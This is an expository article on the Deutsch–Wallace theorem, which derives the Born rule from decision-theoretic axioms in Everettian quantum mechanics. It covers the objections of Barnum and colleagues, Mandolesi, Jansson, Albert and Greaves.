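# The Deutsch–Wallace theorem: deriving the Born rule from rational choice over branches

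## Deutsch's 1999 argument: a bet on which every outcome occurs

The Deutsch–Wallace theorem concerns rational choice under the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this interpretation there is no collapse, so every outcome of a measurement occurs. According to the theorem, an agent who accepts this picture, and whose preferences obey certain axioms, must bet on measurements as if the outcomes had the probabilities given by the Born rule. The physicist David Deutsch gave the first version in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999). The philosopher of physics David Wallace reconstructed and defended it in *Everettian Rationality* (2002), and went on to prove stronger versions. Critics question whether rationality requires the axioms, and whether the axioms already assume the conclusion.

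A small bet is enough to raise the problem. An electron's spin along a vertical axis always comes out either up or down when someone measures it. Beforehand the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two possibilities:

|ψ⟩ = a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

The numbers a and b are amplitudes. They may be complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. Suppose a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays 10 euros if the spin comes out up and nothing if it comes out down. The textbook method values the ticket using the Born rule, under which the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude's size. If the squares are 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, the ticket is worth about 6.67 euros to someone who cares only about average winnings.

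In the textbook account, measurement makes the superposition collapse at random onto one of its parts. Everettians drop the collapse. The superposition then spreads from the electron to the measuring device and the person reading it. In one part of the total state, the device shows "up" and the agent has won 10 euros; in another, it shows "down" and the agent has won nothing. Decoherence, the physical process that suppresses interference between these parts, keeps them from noticeably affecting each other. Each part is called a branch, which is a roughly classical course of events within the universal quantum state. A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, relative to the branch it split from. The agent who buys the ticket will have a successor on each branch.

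Wallace distinguishes two problems. The incoherence problem is how probability can make sense when every outcome occurs and the agent may know in advance everything that will happen. Even if that is solved, the quantitative problem remains of why the probabilities should follow the weights, when assigning half to each of the two outcomes seems natural. On the incoherence problem, Wallace relies on the philosopher Simon Saunders, who holds that an agent about to branch should expect to become one successor or the other and be uncertain which. The physicist Lev Vaidman places the uncertainty after the branching, when each successor exists but has not yet looked at the result. Deutsch's derivation bears mainly on the quantitative problem, although Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, report that he later claimed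 it addressed both.

### What decision theory supplies

Decision theory studies the structure of an agent's preferences, not their content. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace (2002) gives the example of someone who jumps into an alligator pit, which is unusual but not irrational in this narrow sense. Someone who prefers alligators to snakes, snakes to scorpions, and scorpions to alligators is irrational, because those preferences are circular.

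An agent's utility for a consequence is a number that measures how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. The standard way to derive these probabilities is through a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. In the best-known one, proved by the statistician L. J. Savage, an agent counts one event as more probable than another if she would rather stake a prize on it. Given enough preferences of this kind, and some assumptions about how finely events divide, exactly one set of numerical probabilities fits her preferences. But another agent can obey all of Savage's axioms and have quite different probabilities for the same events.

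Physics seems to need more than that. The half-life of carbon-14 is about 5,700 years, so a given nucleus has a one-half chance of decaying in that time, and this chance seems to be objective. Philosophers connect objective chances to personal degrees of belief with the Principal Principle, which David Lewis named in 1980. In Brown and Ben Porath's version, a rational agent who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no other information that overrides this, believes in the event to degree x. One-world theories in practice postulate the principle. Wallace recounts that Lewis himself could see only "dimly" how the facts he identified with chances could constrain anyone's beliefs. An Everettian could also postulate that weight plays the role of chance, and the philosopher David Papineau has argued that this would leave the Everett interpretation no worse off than its rivals. Deutsch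 wanted to derive the link rather than postulate it.

### The derivation

Deutsch's agent believes all of quantum theory except its probability rule, and does not know what "probability" means. She meets the ordinary requirements of decision theory except those that mention probability, so she cannot, for instance, assume at the start that she should maximise expected utility. Deutsch grants that applying even this reduced decision theory to quantum events is a substantive assumption that physics alone could never settle.

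An act here is a physical process the agent can choose. The acts Deutsch considers are games in which someone prepares a system in a known state, measures it, and hands over a reward that depends on the result. The payoff on a branch is the utility of the reward that the successor there receives. The value of a game is the guaranteed payoff that the agent would find exactly as good as playing. Deutsch reasons that she must have such a value for each game because she will either accept or refuse any price someone names.

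Three principles govern these values. Additivity means that two separate payoffs, such as 3 and 4, are exactly as good as a single payoff of their sum, 7. Substitutability means that if one result of a compound game is a further game, replacing that further game with another of equal value leaves the value of the whole unchanged. The zero-sum rule means that a game worth V to the player is worth −V to a banker with the same preferences, who loses whatever the player wins.

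Additivity is a strong assumption. Wallace points out that most people would rather have 100,000 euros than a luxury cruise, while a billionaire might pay that much for the cruise, so the worth of a thing depends on what one already has. If the axioms held for stakes of any size, it would even be reasonable to bet one's house on a million-to-one chance of winning Europe's yearly output. They are a fair approximation for small stakes, however, and Wallace's longer paper still reaches the Born rule after replacing additivity with axioms modelled on Savage's, so any weak point in the argument lies elsewhere.

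Now take a spin state with equal amplitudes, each equal to 1/√2, and a game that pays 10 on up and 0 on down. Call its value V. Suppose the agent must also hand back 10 whatever happens. The payoffs become 0 and −10, and by additivity this game is worth V − 10. Suppose instead that she plays banker in the original game. She pays out 10 on one branch and nothing on the other, so her payoffs are −10 and 0, and by the zero-sum rule her position is worth −V. In both cases the payoffs are 0 and −10, on two outcomes of equal amplitude. Deutsch therefore equates the two values:

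−V = V − 10, so V = 5.

Deutsch calls this the pivotal result. A number that looks like an average over equal probabilities follows from premises that don't involve probability, and he describes the step as deriving a "tends to" from a "does".

Most of what follows is bookkeeping, but clever bookkeeping. Four equal amplitudes are easy: play an equal two-way game, and on each branch replace the payoff with another equal two-way game of the same value. Repeating the move gives 8, 16 and so on, and in each case the value is the plain average of the payoffs. Three equal amplitudes need a trick. Let v be the value of a game with equal amplitudes and payoffs 11, 9 and 0. Build a game with a fourth outcome, equal in amplitude to the others, that pays v. The agent now gets either the three-way game, which is worth v, or v itself, so the four-way game must be worth v too. Yet its value is also the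 average of its four payoffs:

(11 + 9 + 0 + v)/4 = v, so v = 20/3.

Those payoffs are needed for the bet with unequal weights, where up has weight 2/3 and pays 10, and down has weight 1/3 and pays 0. Deutsch couples an auxiliary system to the electron before the measurement. If the spin is up, the auxiliary system goes into an equal superposition of two states labelled +1 and −1. If the spin is down, it goes into a state labelled 0. The up part, with amplitude √(2/3), divides into two parts, each with amplitude √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3). The down part already has amplitude √(1/3), so there are now three parts of equal amplitude.

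Suppose the agent also receives the number on the auxiliary system as an extra payoff. On the up side, this is an equal game for +1 or −1, which is worth 0 by the pivotal result. On the down side, the extra payoff is 0. Substitutability therefore implies that the extra game does not change the value of the bet. Additivity allows the two games to be treated as a single game with payoffs 10 + 1 = 11, 10 − 1 = 9, and 0, all on equal amplitudes. Its value is 20/3, so the original bet is also worth 20/3, which matches the Born rule's 2/3 of 10 plus 1/3 of 0. The same method handles any weights that are ratios of whole numbers.

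For irrational weights, the proof bounds the bet's value using games with rational weights. Suppose a bet pays 10 on up, which has weight 1/√2 (about 0.7071), and 0 on down. Wallace's version of this step starts with a game that has weight 0.707 on up and is therefore worth 7.07. It then replaces the payoff of 0 on the down branch with a further game that pays 10 on just enough weight to make up the difference. This can only improve matters for the agent's successors, so the bet is worth at least 7.07. Starting instead from weight 0.708 and reducing the payoff to 0 on a small part of the up branch shows that the bet is worth at most 7.08. With rational weights closer to 1/√2, the two bounds converge on 10/√2.

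Amplitudes can also differ in phase, the angle of a complex number, which does not affect the number's size. A physical operation can change the phase of each outcome's state separately. Performing it after the measurement changes no payoff, so the agent does not care about it. Performing it before the measurement leads to the same final state, so she should not care about phases before the measurement either. Only the squared sizes of the amplitudes matter. The value of any game with finitely many outcomes is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its weight.

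Deutsch takes the Born rule to mean that a rational agent will bet as if outcomes were random. The agent herself would deny that random processes occur.

### Which state carries which payoff

The objection came within months. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, traced it to Deutsch's notation, in which he labels each state by the payoff that goes with it. The label hides a difference between the two games he equates in the pivotal step. Writing the spins back in makes it visible:

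| Game | Payoff on up | Payoff on down |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 |
| Original, with 10 handed back | 0 | −10 |
| Banker in the original | −10 | 0 |

The last two rows contain the same payoffs but attach them to opposite spins. Let A be the game that pays 10 on up and 0 on down, and let B be the game with those payoffs exchanged. Additivity and the zero-sum rule imply only that V(A) + V(B) = 10. To get 5 for each, one must also assume that exchanging the payoffs doesn't change the game's value, so that V(A) = V(B).

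Barnum and colleagues show that the extra premise is independent by describing a rule that breaks it. Under this rule, the result "up" always occurs, so A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. The sum is 10 as required, but the pivotal result is false. Finkelstein, one of the five, had worked a similar counterexample with payoffs of 1 and 0 in a short note also titled *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*. He remarks that the two games would be equal in value if their outcomes were equally probable, but this is what Deutsch does not want to assume.

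Their other rival rule ignores the sizes of amplitudes and takes the plain average over all outcomes whose amplitude is not zero. They saw no reason why exchanging payoffs should be harmless for equal amplitudes but not for unequal ones, since amplitudes were so far just numbers with no known connection to probability. On this rule the bet with weights 2/3 and 1/3 is worth 5. They believed that the rule satisfied all of Deutsch's assumptions, but said they could not be sure without a precise statement of substitutability. Their case is less convincing here, because Deutsch's auxiliary system turns that bet into a game with three outcomes, which the averaging rule values at 20/3, though the only change was to add side games worth nothing. The rule satisfies the assumptions only if substitutability does not apply to that replacement, or if a compound game does not count as a single measurement,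 although it amounts to one.

The objection to the pivotal step still stands. The version that the Royal Society published, *Quantum probability from decision theory?* (2000), says that Deutsch made a "crucial hidden assumption that vitiates the force of his argument". It compares this assumption to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives that one has no reason to tell apart. The philosopher Peter Lewis likewise concluded, in *Deutsch on quantum decision theory* (2003), that the derivation begs the question.

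Barnum and his colleagues also objected that ordinary decision theory already yields probabilities once an agent has complete and transitive preferences and obeys the other standard axioms. Wallace concedes that Deutsch did not derive the concept of probability, or the existence of uncertainty, from nothing. Deutsch can still claim to have derived the particular probabilities, which Savage's axioms leave open. The five critics preferred to derive these from Gleason's 1957 theorem, which shows that the Born rule is the only way to assign probabilities to the results of all possible measurements on a system with at least three independent states, provided that the probability of a result does not depend on what else one measures alongside it. Wallace answers that an Everettian would first need a reason to assign probabilities to branches at all, and that once decision theory has supplied one,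 Deutsch's derivation is much shorter.

### Measurement neutrality

In a reply published in 2003, Wallace argues that the main objection depends on treating measurement as primitive. If a theory includes collapse but doesn't explain what physically happens during it, "up always occurs" is a possible law of collapse, and Deutsch's premises don't exclude it. The Everett interpretation has no collapse for such a law to govern. In this interpretation, a measurement is a physical process like any other, and the same process can fit the descriptions of two different games.

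The exchange of payoffs is a case of this. Suppose a machine receives an electron in the equal-amplitude state, flips its spin, turning up into down and down into up, then reads it and pays 0 for up and 10 for down. The flip leaves the equal-amplitude state unchanged. One can treat the flip as the last stage of preparing the electron, in which case the machine plays game B on that state. One can equally treat it as the first stage of the measurement, in which case an electron that enters with spin up leads to a payoff of 10 and one that enters with spin down leads to 0, which is game A. Both descriptions apply to the same sequence of physical events, so the agent can hardly value the two games differently. With unequal amplitudes the flip would exchange the weights and produce a different state, so the argument would fail, as it should. March's *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?*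 repeats Wallace's later description of the theorem as, at its core, a symmetry argument.

Laplace also based probabilities on symmetry, such as that of a fair coin. But the coin lands on only one side, so something in its initial motion or in the laws must break the symmetry, and any probabilities have to come from whatever breaks it. Brown and Ben Porath set out Wallace's point that nothing breaks the symmetry when both outcomes occur.

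The flipping machine shows that one way of playing A is also a way of playing B. The conclusion that A and B have the same value in general also requires the agent to be indifferent among all the ways of playing A, and among all the ways of playing B. Wallace calls this assumption measurement neutrality: a rational agent does not care which physical process carries out a given measurement, so long as the state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. Deutsch never states this assumption, but it is built into his notation, which omits the details of the device.

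It sounds too obvious to mention, but Wallace gives two examples to show that it is not. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles have definite positions in addition to the quantum state. Suppose a particle's quantum state is an equal superposition of two places, one on each side of a midpoint. The state is symmetrical but the particle is not, since it is really in one of the two places, and an agent could reasonably prefer a set-up in which it sits where the money is. Deutsch's argument therefore does not carry over to that theory. The other example is Everettian. One device produces a single branch for spin up and a single branch for spin down. Another contains a random-number generator that spin up sets off, so that there are a trillion branches with up and one with down. An agent who treats all branches as equally likely will be neutral about an even-money bet on up with the first device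 and nearly certain of winning with the second. Measurement neutrality excludes that agent at a stroke. (Whether branches can be counted at all is a separate dispute.)

So the assumption needs a defence. Wallace's preferred one compares the Everett interpretation with the collapse story. If devices caused collapse by some unexplained power, that power might vary from one device to the next, and the odds with it. In the Everett interpretation, a measuring device has no such power. By definition, every measuring device magnifies a microscopic superposition to everyday scale, decoherence follows, and the agent's successors find themselves on separate branches. If nothing else about the device is relevant to which result the agent should expect, her bets should depend only on the state and the quantity measured. A more natural defence is that whatever result she gets with one device, she would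 have got the same with the other. Wallace does not rely on this, because it is doubtful whether such counterfactuals make sense when the result is uncertain.

This is a substantive reply to Barnum and his colleagues, because it replaces a bare premise about equal amplitudes with one that mentions neither amplitudes nor probability, and explains why an Everettian can use the premise and they cannot. It is less effective against the agent with the trillion branches, who thinks the physical difference between the two devices is relevant. Wallace replies that the second device is just the first with a randomiser attached. In his view, either up or down will occur, and if up occurs, something random then happens inside the machine that does not affect her winnings. This is persuasive if she regards branching as uncertainty about which result she will see, but it does not yet give her a reason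 to ignore the number of her successors if she regards branching as the certain creation of many of them.

Brown and Ben Porath are also not persuaded that it is irrational for an agent to let her odds depend on how a measurement is carried out. They note that the assumption was implicit in Deutsch's 1999 argument, and that Wallace made it explicit in 2003 and derived it from weaker assumptions in his 2012 book.

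## Wallace's theorem: two bets with the same weights

Wallace later derived measurement neutrality instead of assuming it. His 2003 paper had reconstructed Deutsch's proof together with its decision theory, whose axioms he later called "implausibly strong". Wallace's *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005, published in a journal in 2007) assumes much less. The agent compares how likely events are, subject to only three conditions: the comparisons are transitive, at least one event is not impossible, and adding outcomes to an event makes it more likely unless those outcomes are certain not to happen. A further premise, equivalence, links these comparisons to quantum mechanics by making events of equal weight equally likely.

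Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), which became a book chapter in 2010, proves equivalence, formerly a premise, as a lemma and derives measurement neutrality from the final theorem. His 2012 book, *The Emergent Multiverse*, uses the same ten axioms. The agent again accepts the Everett interpretation and knows the quantum state of her branch, although knowing the weights would be enough.

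### The ten axioms

A unitary transformation is a rule that turns each initial state into a final state and preserves total weight. Without collapse, a single unitary transformation can represent a whole act, from preparing an electron to paying out money.

Wallace groups the states that acts lead to in two ways. A macrostate is a set of states that differ only microscopically, and decoherence largely determines the boundaries between macrostates. A reward is a larger set, containing all the macrostates between which the agent has no preference. For example, someone who receives a million dollars by cheque is unlikely to care about its colour.

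| Axiom | What it says |
|---|---|
| Reward availability | The agent can always choose an act that gives all her successors a particular reward. |
| Branching availability | She can split her branch into branches of any weights that add up to 1, without changing her reward. |
| Erasure | For any two states with the same reward, there are acts, one for each state, that lead to exactly the same final state and keep the reward. |
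| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts that are similar enough to it. |
| Ordering | She can rank the available acts, with ties but without circles. |
| Diachronic consistency | If all her successors find one continuation at least as good as another, so does she beforehand. If one of them also strictly prefers it, so does she. |
| Macrostate indifference | She does not care about microscopic differences within a macrostate. |
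| Branching indifference | She does not care whether her branch splits further when no reward changes. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states the acts produce. |
| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, small enough changes to either make no difference. |

The first four are axioms of richness, about the choices open to the agent, and the other six are axioms of rationality. Wallace thinks most of the richness axioms should be uncontroversial, since one can always hand people envelopes of cash and prepare quantum systems in any state. Erasure needs more explanation, so he imagines an agent who collects her winnings and throws the equipment away without recording the result. She can't precisely control how she does this, so if one way of erasing the result is available, Wallace counts them all as available, including two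 that end in the same state.

### Game C and game D

Game C is the bet from Deutsch's derivation, in which an electron has weight 2/3 on up and 1/3 on down, and the agent receives 10 euros on up. Game D uses a system with three possible results, each of weight 1/3, and pays 10 euros on results 1 and 2. The games produce these states:

C: √(2/3)|up⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|unpaid⟩

D: √(1/3)|1⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|2⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|3⟩|unpaid⟩

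By branching availability, the winning successor in C can make another measurement, with two equally weighted results X and Y and no money at stake. (Wallace's informal account credits this split to erasure, but his formal proof uses branching availability.) As with Deutsch's auxiliary system, this leaves three branches of equal amplitude:

C with split: √(1/3)|X⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|Y⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|down⟩|unpaid⟩

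The winning successor has 10 euros either way, so by branching indifference she does not mind whether the split happens. Nothing changes for the losing successor. By diachronic consistency, the original agent is therefore indifferent between C and C with the split.

The state now has the same weights and payments as D, but the records still differ. By erasure, there are acts that take X and 1 to a common state e₁, Y and 2 to e₂, and down and 3 to e₃, while leaving the money where it is. Both games then end in the same state:

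√(1/3)|e₁⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|e₂⟩|paid⟩ + √(1/3)|e₃⟩|unpaid⟩

The successors are indifferent to the erasures, again by branching indifference, which covers any act that leaves the reward unchanged. Diachronic consistency then makes the original agent indifferent to adding the erasures to either bet. State supervenience makes her indifferent between the two extended games, because they produce the same state. Since ordering makes indifference transitive, she is indifferent between C and D.

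This works only if the weights match. Unitary transformations preserve weight, so splitting and erasing within a reward cannot change its total weight. The same method, without the split, also repairs the step that Barnum and his colleagues attacked. If up and down have equal weights, a bet on up and a bet on down lead to the same state after erasure, so exchanging the payoffs makes no difference.

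Under Wallace's equivalence lemma, which generalises the example, an agent must be indifferent between two acts that give each reward the same total weight. Suppose one act gives a reward on branches of weight 1/2 and 1/6, and another gives the same reward on two branches of weight 1/3 each. Splitting each branch of the first act in half gives weights of 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. Splitting each branch of the second in the ratio 3 to 1 gives the same four weights. Branching availability allows any positive weights, so irrational weights don't need the separate treatment they needed in Deutsch's proof.

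### From equal weights to the Born rule

The next step is to prove the dominance lemma, that more weight on a better reward is preferable. Suppose one act gives a good reward weight 0.7 and a worse reward weight 0.3, while a second act gives them weights 0.6 and 0.4. By the equivalence lemma, both can be treated as acts with branches of weight 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The two acts give the same rewards on the first and last branches, but the agent's successor on the branch of weight 0.1 does better under the first act. Diachronic consistency then requires the original agent to prefer the first act.

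The argument depends on the agent caring at all about the branch of weight 0.1. Wallace argues that if she ignored one outcome of that weight, equivalence would require her to ignore them all. But she could split her future into ten such outcomes, and would then care about nothing in her future.

Utilities come from comparing rewards with bets. Give a holiday utility 1 and nothing utility 0. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a good dinner and an act that gives her the holiday with weight 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The dinner then has utility 0.3. Now take an act that leads to the holiday with weight 0.2, the dinner with weight 0.5 and nothing with weight 0.3. The successors who get the dinner would be equally happy to exchange it for the bet on the holiday. By diachronic consistency, the original act is as good as one that gives the holiday with weight 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and dominance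 ranks all such acts by that number. In general, the expected utility of an act U is

EU(U) = Σ w(r)u(r),

where the sum runs over the rewards r, w(r) is the weight U gives to r, and u(r) is the utility of r. The Born rule theorem says that the agent prefers U to V exactly when EU(U) is greater than EU(V). The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Deutsch's additivity has disappeared, so the agent may value a second 10 euros less than the first. The continuity axioms rule out rewards that are infinitely or infinitesimally better than others, and extend the result to acts with infinitely many rewards.

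The mathematician André Mandolesi checked the proof line by line in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2017) and found it mostly correct, with errors that seemed fixable. For instance, Erasure lacked the condition that the two initial states have equal size, and no unitary transformation can make states of different sizes match. Macrostate indifference turned out to be unnecessary, but the theorem needs an extra axiom saying that the agent prefers at least one act to another. If she is indifferent to everything, any set of weights will fit her preferences.

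The most serious gap is in the argument about ignored branches. Wallace assumes that an agent who ignores each of ten branches must ignore all ten together. In ordinary decision theory one proves this by changing the payoffs on one branch at a time, but unitarity links what happens on different branches, so the intermediate acts may not exist. Mandolesi suggests defining an ignorable event as one with weight zero, where the agent has no successors. This saves the proof, but diachronic consistency then includes the claim that every successor counts, however small her weight, which was supposed to be a result.

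### Agents and their successors

Wallace defends diachronic consistency by appealing to what agency requires. Carrying out a decision takes time, and nobody could do it if her preferences kept changing along the way. People do sometimes disagree with their later selves, as when someone makes a friend promise not to let her order a third glass of wine. But this conflict is local, because she relies on the friend to keep the promise and expects to be glad of it the next morning. Everettian agents branch at least trillions of times per second, so Wallace argues that they could not act at all if they generally disagreed with their successors.

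A sceptic might answer that perhaps rational action is impossible in such a universe. Wallace replies that following the Born rule satisfies all his axioms, so at least one rational strategy exists. Mandolesi (2018) objects that this shows only that the axioms are consistent, not that rationality requires them.

He also finds two ideas in diachronic consistency. The first, agreement over time, already follows from state supervenience. The second is that preferences on one branch ignore what happens on the others, and he gives an example against it. A free ticket pays 1,000 dollars on up and nothing on down. A gamble pays 1,000 dollars on up and costs 100 dollars on down. Up and down have equal weights in both. Suppose the agent prefers the gamble to doing nothing. Diachronic consistency then requires her to prefer taking the ticket, and then taking the gamble on the branch where the ticket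 loses, to taking the ticket alone. Yet both plans leave some successors with 1,000 dollars, and only the combined plan leaves any with a loss. To prefer it, she must think that the extra winning branches make the winners count for more in total. The Born rule would raise their weight from 1/2 to 3/4, but she cannot use it because it has not yet been derived.

This is a good objection, because Wallace's point about agency does not answer it. If the losing successor turns down the gamble because other successors already have 1,000 dollars, she and the original agent agree completely. One can still say that she has no reason to consider people on branches that cannot affect her, but that is a separate claim about what she should care about. It resembles the independence principle of ordinary decision theory, which is controversial.

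### Branching that no one controls

A more practical defence of branching indifference is that branching happens constantly, and agents can neither control it nor keep track of it. Wallace (2005) argues that an agent who wanted as many successors as possible would have to monitor every radioactive decay that might split her branch, though he grants that her goal does not seem unreasonable at first sight. She would also have to estimate how much branching each choice would cause over the rest of the universe's history, since there would never be a moment when she could add up the results. The argument appears in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that Wallace warns readers not to assume he still endorses.

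Wallace compares her to a man who wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. The man could do nothing to get closer to this goal, so his choices would have to depend on something else. In the later proof, Wallace adds that physics does not define a number of branches for the agent to care about.

Mandolesi replies that there may be other ways of comparing sets of branches, perhaps by averaging over different levels of detail, and that not knowing of a good one does not show that none exists. He also finds an ambiguity in "reward". If a reward is a prize, such as 10 euros, splitting the branch leaves it unchanged, but the agent may care about things other than prizes. If a reward is everything that matters to her, splitting leaves it unchanged only if she is already indifferent to splitting. The second reading makes the axiom true by definition, so the case for being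 indifferent to splitting rests entirely on the practical argument. The philosopher Alastair Wilson also criticises Wallace's arguments for the axiom but defends the axiom on different grounds, as part of a view that treats other branches as alternative possibilities.

Erasure is physically problematic because it requires the agent to remove every trace of a result, including her own memory of it, while branches stay separate because the environment keeps records of what happened on each. Mandolesi argues that the axioms rely on both the records and their removal. He adds that if two successors could perform matching erasures at the same time, two distinct branches would evolve into one state, which unitarity forbids. The example of C and D compares the results of alternative choices, so it doesn't require branches to merge, but it does require the final states to match exactly. In 2005 Wallace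 suspected that realistic physics would not allow such erasure, since the information would disperse but still exist in principle. He thought the argument could do without erasure, but the later proof makes it an axiom.

Continuity raises the question of why small weights should matter less. Suppose a bet pays 1,000 dollars on up and costs 1,000,000 dollars on down, and the electron is meant to be entirely in the up state. Any imprecision in the preparation creates a losing branch of tiny weight. Wallace argues that no physical agent can distinguish between acts with unlimited precision, so an agent's preferences cannot depend on differences too small to distinguish. Mandolesi answers that the agent might instead refuse the bet, since without the Born rule she has no reason to dismiss the losing branch. This objection does not affect the step from C to D, which does not use continuity. But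 the same worry applies to decoherence, because physicists usually ignore the remaining interference between branches because its weight is small.

### Symmetry and state supervenience

Wallace remarks that the core of his argument is that symmetries of the quantum state constrain the probabilities, which is not really a decision-theoretic point. If the two results have equal weights, swapping which result wins leaves the final state unchanged once the records are erased. In a one-world theory, something has to break this symmetry, as with a fair coin.

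The difference shows up in state supervenience. In a one-world theory, two bets can lead to the same quantum state even though one pays the agent and the other doesn't. She can use the state at most to work out her chances, and she needs a rule for doing so. In the Everett interpretation, the state contains all the payments, so two acts that produce the same state appear to give her the same thing. Wallace adds that there is no fact about exactly when or how finely branches divide, so the agent cannot care about the details of how the state came about.

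Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability* (2016), argues that this is still not enough. The axiom applies even when the agent starts from different states, in which she may have different evidence. Saunders had called the axiom an expression of physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical facts. Jansson points out that physicalism makes an agent's preferences depend on the state she is in when she chooses, but leaves open whether they must depend only on the states her acts would produce.

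Jansson begins with Cyra, who lives in a single world and bets on a coin that lands at random. She bets on heads after seeing 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, but would have bet on tails if she had seen 900 tails. She knows that the chance of heads is the same in both cases, because the coin and the method of tossing are the same, but she doesn't know what that chance is. It is therefore not irrational for her to base her bet on the tosses she has seen.

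Everley is an Everettian who has measured 1,000 electrons with equal weights on + and −, and got + 900 times. Such branches exist. She knows the weights, but nobody has told her that they are probabilities, so she follows the observed frequencies and expects + with a confidence of 0.9. Jansson distinguishes her from someone who knows that a coin is fair and still bets on heads after a long run of heads. That person knows the coin's chances, whereas Everley knows only the weights. Calling her irrational for ignoring the weights assumes that weights should guide expectations, which is what Wallace set out to prove.

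This is a serious objection to the axiom in its full generality, but less clearly to the step from C to D. That step needs only the narrower principle that two acts are equally good if they turn the same initial state into the same final state. Both games start from the same state, so the agent has the same evidence for both. Everley violates this principle too, because she would pay more for a bet on + than for a bet on −, although erasure can make the two bets end in the same state. Differences in evidence can't explain her preference, so she would have to say that the final state leaves out how likely she is to become one successor and not another. Someone who regards branching as uncertainty about what she will see can perhaps say that, but an agent who is certain that she will have all these successors, and cares only about what they receive, cannot.

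The rest of the proof does need comparisons between different starting states. To construct utilities, Wallace has to assume that successors with different records value the same bets in the same way, and Jansson's objection applies fully to that assumption.

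## Three agents who choose differently: Albert, Price and Maudlin

Critics can challenge the claim that rationality requires these axioms by describing a sensible agent who breaks one of them. Several philosophers have tried this, mostly without recommending the agent's choices. The theorem implies that any agent whose choices conflict with the Born rule breaks at least one axiom, so a defender of the axioms must both identify the violation and show that it is irrational.

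### Albert: body mass

In *Probability in the Everett picture* (2010), the philosopher David Albert describes an agent who multiplies the weight of each branch by her body mass there, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose an electron has equal weights on up and down, and her successors will have a mass of 90 kg on the up branch and 60 kg on the down branch. The products are 0.5 × 90 = 45 and 0.5 × 60 = 30, so she gives 0.6 of her concern to the up branch and 0.4 to the down branch. A ticket that pays 10 euros on up is worth 6 euros to her, but only 5 to an agent who follows the Born rule. If the ticket costs 5.50 euros, she buys it and the other agent doesn't.

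The supposed reason is that there is more of her on the branch where she is fatter. Albert isn't serious about this and offers the rule only as a counterexample. Her fatness has no value for her and affects only how much each branch counts. Someone at a conference suggested to Albert that she must simply like being fat, in which case her mass is part of her reward and she may be following the Born rule after all. In his answer, recorded in *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), he removes the branching and gives her one button that will certainly make her fat and another that will certainly make her thin. She doesn't mind which she presses.

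David Papineau, who commented on Albert's talk, distinguished the caring that goes with wanting, which is a matter of taste, from the caring that goes with expecting, which is supposed to respond to features of the world. Albert's agent cares about fat branches in the second way. Papineau did not know whether caring this way could be rational, but he suspected that Albert was right and that the proof does not force the Born rule on Everettians.

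Wallace replies that the agent breaks diachronic consistency. Suppose both successors would normally have a mass of 75 kg, so that the ticket is worth 5 euros. If the winner fattens to 90 kg and the loser diets to 60 kg, the ticket is worth 6. The agent would pay almost a euro on each branch for minders to enforce these diets. Neither successor cares about body mass, and both would rather keep the money. Because branching never stops, she would always be trying to control her successors in this way.

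This is a good reply. Unlike in Mandolesi's example of the ticket and the gamble, the agent and her successors really are in conflict. She cannot avoid the conflict by fixing her concern at the moment of branching and ignoring later changes in mass. Successors who have only just separated have the same mass, so she would follow the Born rule. To depart from it, she has to use their masses at some later date, which gives her a reason to interfere with their diets until then.

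The objection survives if one replaces body mass with something that differs as soon as the branches separate. Suppose the measuring device lights a red lamp on up and a green lamp on down, and the agent multiplies the weight of the red branch by 1.5. Her concern again splits 0.6 to 0.4, but nothing her successors do later can change which lamp came on, so she has no reason to interfere with them. She breaks state supervenience instead. After erasure, a bet on up and a bet on down can end in the same state, yet she values one at 6 euros and the other at 4. Wallace makes the same complaint about an agent who calculates weights from a quantum state other than the real one. The dispute is then the one that arose with Jansson's Everley, about whether the final state contains everything that should matter to the agent. (Albert's main complaint, that advice about betting does not explain the frequencies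 people observe, is a separate one.)

### Greaves's caring measure

Albert's agent treats concern for a branch as separate from uncertainty about which branch she will be on. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), argues that Everettians should also think of weights as degrees of concern, separate from uncertainty. Greaves rejects the uncertainty before branching that Saunders and Wallace rely on. If Alice is about to measure a spin, she should be certain that she will see up and certain that she will see down, although no single successor will see both. She can be uncertain only if there is some fact she doesn't know, and here there isn't one.

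Greaves argues that decision theory still applies because Alice has several futures to care about. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that there will be future people connected to one's present self in the right way. All of Alice's successors meet this condition, but Parfit's view does not settle how she should weigh one successor's interests against another's.

In one of Greaves's examples, an agent must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her successor on the up branch must eat olives, which she hates, and her successor on the down branch gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Let chocolate have utility 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the down branch has weight 2/3, the Born rule gives signing an expected utility of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so she should sign. Greaves interprets the weights as a caring measure,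 which represents how much the agent should care about each successor. On this interpretation, the agent signs because she cares twice as much about the successor who gets chocolate as about the one who gets olives.

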